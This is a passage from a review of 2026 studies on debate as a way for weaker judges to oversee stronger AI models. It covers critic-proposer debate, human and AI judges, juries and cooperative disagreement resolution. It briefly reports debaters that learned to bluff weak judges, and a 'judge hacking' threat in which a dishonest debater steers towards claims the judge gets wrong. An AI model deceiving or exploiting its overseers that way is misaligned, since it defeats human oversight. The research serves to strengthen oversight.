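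Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them less inclined to follow the model and more accurate on the questions it got wrong, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The probabilities they gave were also somewhat further from the truth than those of people who did not read the arguments. Reading both sides seems to have reduced deference in general, which improves accuracy when the model is wrong and lowers it when the model is right. The benefit on the model's wrong answers came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs another test.

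Searching for outside evidence did not solve the problem either. In a further experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people researched the model's long answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

### When a critic helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate mainly with open consultancy and hid nothing from the judge. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. In debate, another copy of the same model acted as critic, first deciding whether it agreed with the solution and then arguing for its view. A weaker model from the same developer judged whether the solution was right.

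Elasky and colleagues took their problems from 976 programming tasks and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where a solver must work out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. They chose these problems because a program can check the answers.

They scored the judge by macro-F1, a measure that treats "right" and "wrong" verdicts as equally important. For each kind of verdict, let *h* be the number of times the judge gives it correctly, *f* the number of times the judge gives it by mistake, and *m* the number of times the judge should have given it but did not. The F1 score is

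2*h* / (2*h* + *f* + *m*),

and macro-F1 is the average of the scores for the two verdicts. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts everything is 60% accurate, but scores 75% for "right" and 0% for "wrong", which averages 37.5%. Now suppose a judge with one advocate accepts 54 right solutions and 30 wrong ones, and a critic reduces the 30 to 20. Accuracy rises from 64% to 74%, and macro-F1 from about 55% to 71%.

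The table gives the change in macro-F1 from open consultancy to debate for the five pairings. The last column shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves, first with one advocate and then with a critic added.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
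| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% and 13% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% and 29% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

Only the first three changes, all gains, are statistically significant. A simpler prompt improved the judge's accuracy with one advocate, which reduced the first gain to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider this lower figure more reliable for that pairing.

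Macro-F1 can rise without the judge learning anything, because it penalises a judge who nearly always gives the same verdict. If 60 of 100 solutions are right, a judge who accepts 90% of all solutions at random scores about 44%, and one who accepts half at random scores about 49%. But a judge who simply rejected more solutions at random would also reject more right ones. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as before, so the critic gave them useful information.

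Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps under two conditions. The critic must tell right solutions from wrong ones better than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of taking it on trust. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. The small gpt-oss model, for instance, tended to summarise the disagreement and then pick a side.

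Every debater, including the two that did not help, was better at checking solutions than at finding them, so this advantage was not enough to make a debater helpful. Whether a critic helps seems to depend on how it compares with the judge, not on how its checking compares with its own solving.

The experiment had only five pairings, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so it cannot show that both are necessary. Testing that would require one pairing of a good critic with a judge who only summarises, and another of a careful judge with a critic who is no better. The findings about the judges' habits on the programming tasks also come from a sample of about 20 transcripts for each kind of verdict.

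These results are better evidence for a capable second opinion than for opposition. The critic was free to agree, and nobody rewarded it for making the judge reject a solution. Later speeches rarely changed the verdict. On the successful pairings, judges who heard only the critic's opening gave the same verdict as those who heard the full debate in 94–99% of cases. Adding a second advocate did not replace the critic, since judges who heard two independent consultants on the programming tasks still did worse than judges who heard a debate.

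In the successful pairings, the judge was also about as accurate as the critic, within three points. A user could have done about as well by accepting the critic's verdict without a judge. The judge becomes important when nobody can trust the critic, which this experiment did not test. In the debate-training experiments at Google DeepMind, critics facing a weak judge learned to bluff, and a judge who checks every criticism would be a safeguard there.

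### People and models as judges of the same debates

Kenton's and Elasky's judges were all language models, which are cheaper than people and may behave differently. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared human and model judges on the same material. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technical developments. One topic was supersonic aircraft. Someone who believes such planes never existed will probably also get the details of American policy towards them wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters.

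The human part of the study involved 507 people, about half of whom began with a false general belief about their topic. Each judged one case, picking a statement, then reading a debate or questioning a lone advocate, and then picking again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with a debate. With one advocate, who had to argue for the false statement half the time, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Because the people who read a debate happened to start below 50%, their accuracy would have risen by almost nine of the 16 points on average even if they had all tossed a coin for their second answer. The percentages imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people, so the final gap between debate and consultancy could easily be due to chance, as could the amount by which 57.6% exceeds 50%. The result agrees with that of Rahman and colleagues, whose judges started from about the same accuracy in both conditions.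 Their study is better evidence that debate beats an assigned advocate, because it has many more judgments.

People who had read a debate had some idea of when they were right. Among those who deliberated afterwards or judged alone, 61.3% were right overall, but 74% were right among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. An overseer could accept only confident verdicts, though a threshold of 85 would leave only about a quarter of the verdicts.

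AI judges gave mixed results. Without any instruction about what to believe, most already picked the right statement before the debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read both sides, which is no better than guessing. Three other commercial models hardly changed.

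A judge who already knows the answer gains little from a debate and may be talked out of the right answer, which may explain much of the difference between people and models. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them, which also fits the 2024 trials. They did not deliberately vary the gap in ability between judge and debaters, so their suggestion remains a guess.

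They also tried to give AI judges false beliefs by instruction. Oddly, debate made Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a true belief slightly more accurate (91% to 93%) and those with a false belief less accurate (13% to 8%). A lone advocate lowered the first group's accuracy to 75% and raised the second's to 21%. Each judge seems to have found arguments for its own side in the debate and kept its belief, whereas a lone advocate for the other side gave it no such arguments. But the judges were instructed both to answer from an assigned perspective and to revise it for good reasons, so the results may partly reflect how Claude balances the two instructions. Under the same instructions, debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with a false belief from 3.5% to 20.2%.

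In the COVID-19 experiment, people with prior beliefs did not become more entrenched in this way. Mainstream and sceptical judges each gained about seven points from a debate. But a lone advocate for the wrong answer persuaded 60% of the mainstream judges who had started out right to switch to it, compared with 39% of the sceptics, who may simply be slower to believe an adviser. As a result, debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, though the sceptics' figure could be due to chance.

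### Juries

Carro and colleagues also combined the human judges' verdicts by majority vote. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. These post-debate results were the best in the study, but the same people judging individually were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so voting added only one to four points.

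Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy. In groups of two to four people who talked for up to ten minutes after reading the debate, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. People who discussed the case with two AI models improved from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

Discussion can make panels of AI judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel and gave one or two of them a false belief. When the panel had to reach a consensus, its accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because panels with a correct majority abandoned the correct answer. When consensus was not required, the judges mainly moved towards the majority view.

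Minorities that were right gave up their answer more often than minorities that were wrong. On the three-judge panels, right minorities abandoned their answer 25.8% of the time, while wrong minorities adopted the right answer 17.7% of the time. With seven judges, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The judges who were right had reported more confidence, so low confidence does not explain the difference. This is limited evidence against debate, which relies on truth having an advantage in argument. The judges may have been more reluctant to give up the false beliefs than the true ones, and the difference on the three-judge panels was not statistically significant once Carro and colleagues adjusted for confidence.

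The pattern reversed on panels of different models with different invented backgrounds. When these panels had seven judges, minorities changed their answer 11.1% of the time when they were right and 27.8% of the time when they were wrong, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. On panels of seven identical judges, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The researchers varied the models and the backgrounds together, so either could be responsible for the difference. Panels of seven were not reliably more accurate than panels of three. Both findings fit the view that the independence of judges' errors matters more than the number of judges.

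Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that errors shared by a whole jury are a particular danger if the debaters can find them. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that a judge's systematic mistakes could let a dishonest debater win, and it suggests diverse juries as a partial remedy. The paper also holds that the worst case matters more than the average, because a debater may be able to steer the argument towards a claim the judge gets wrong.

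A jury can reduce this danger if its judges make mistakes independently of one another. Suppose each of five such judges is wrong about 50 claims in 1,000. A majority of them will then be wrong about only one claim in 1,000 on average. A debater who is assigned a random claim will almost never benefit from the jury's mistakes. A debater who can choose among all 1,000 may still find the one the jury gets wrong, though the search will take longer. If all five judges are instead wrong about the same 50 claims, the debater can exploit any of the 50, and the jury is no better than a single judge. The trials by Carro and colleagues do not test this danger, since their debaters argued for fixed statements and could not look for ones the judges would get wrong.

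### Advocates who may change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, asked whether the two advocates should be opponents at all. They borrowed from human mediation, where a mediator helps the parties find out what they really disagree about. Their procedure works like this:

1. Two different models answer a hard question, and the researchers keep the cases where the models disagree and one of them is right.
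2. Each model reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, which is the premise or step on which the disagreement turns.
3. Each model updates how confident it is, then keeps its answer or adopts the other one.
4. They repeat this until they agree, or for at most five turns.
5. A weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

In the comparison debates, each model had to stick to its first answer for all five turns. The judge could also see two cases written by models that never read each other's arguments. The 620 questions came from expert-level tests in science and other fields. The table gives the average accuracy of the two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

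| What the judge saw | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| A debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Two independent cases | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |

Across both pairs, judges' accuracy averaged 62.1% with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate. One of the two debaters was always right, so a judge choosing between them at random would have scored 50%, and the debates therefore didn't help these judges pick the right side. Judges did better with two independent cases, at 57.0%, so letting the models attack each other seems to have destroyed information in their separate arguments. This is evidence that a weak judge does better with independent arguments than with opposed ones.

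The case for cooperation is weaker than it looks from the averages. The two models agreed on an answer to at least 96% of the questions, and the judge accepted that answer almost every time, so the result mostly measures how well two models resolve a disagreement between themselves. The better model of each pair was right on about 65% of these questions. Always believing the better model would have beaten disagreement resolution by about eight points for GPT-4o and Claude, and lost to it by about three for GLM and Kimi. Someone who does not know which model is better cannot follow that rule, but the GPT-4o and Claude result shows that discussion can also lead models to abandon a right answer.

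Whether disagreement resolution beats debate also depends on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude as the advocates, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a stronger judge and ranked the judges by how well they did alone. Disagreement resolution was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judge, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for the two stronger ones. A stronger judge can presumably use the conflict between the advocates, and has little to work with once they agree. The evidence for this reversal comes from a single pair of advocates.

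Jiang and colleagues assume that both models aim to find the right answer, which leaves little reason to make them argue against each other. They say that neither procedure is safe against a fundamentally dishonest model. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for cases where no one can assume that the models aim for the right answer. The cooperative procedure is weak in those cases because, if both models agree on a falsehood, the judge will nearly always accept it.
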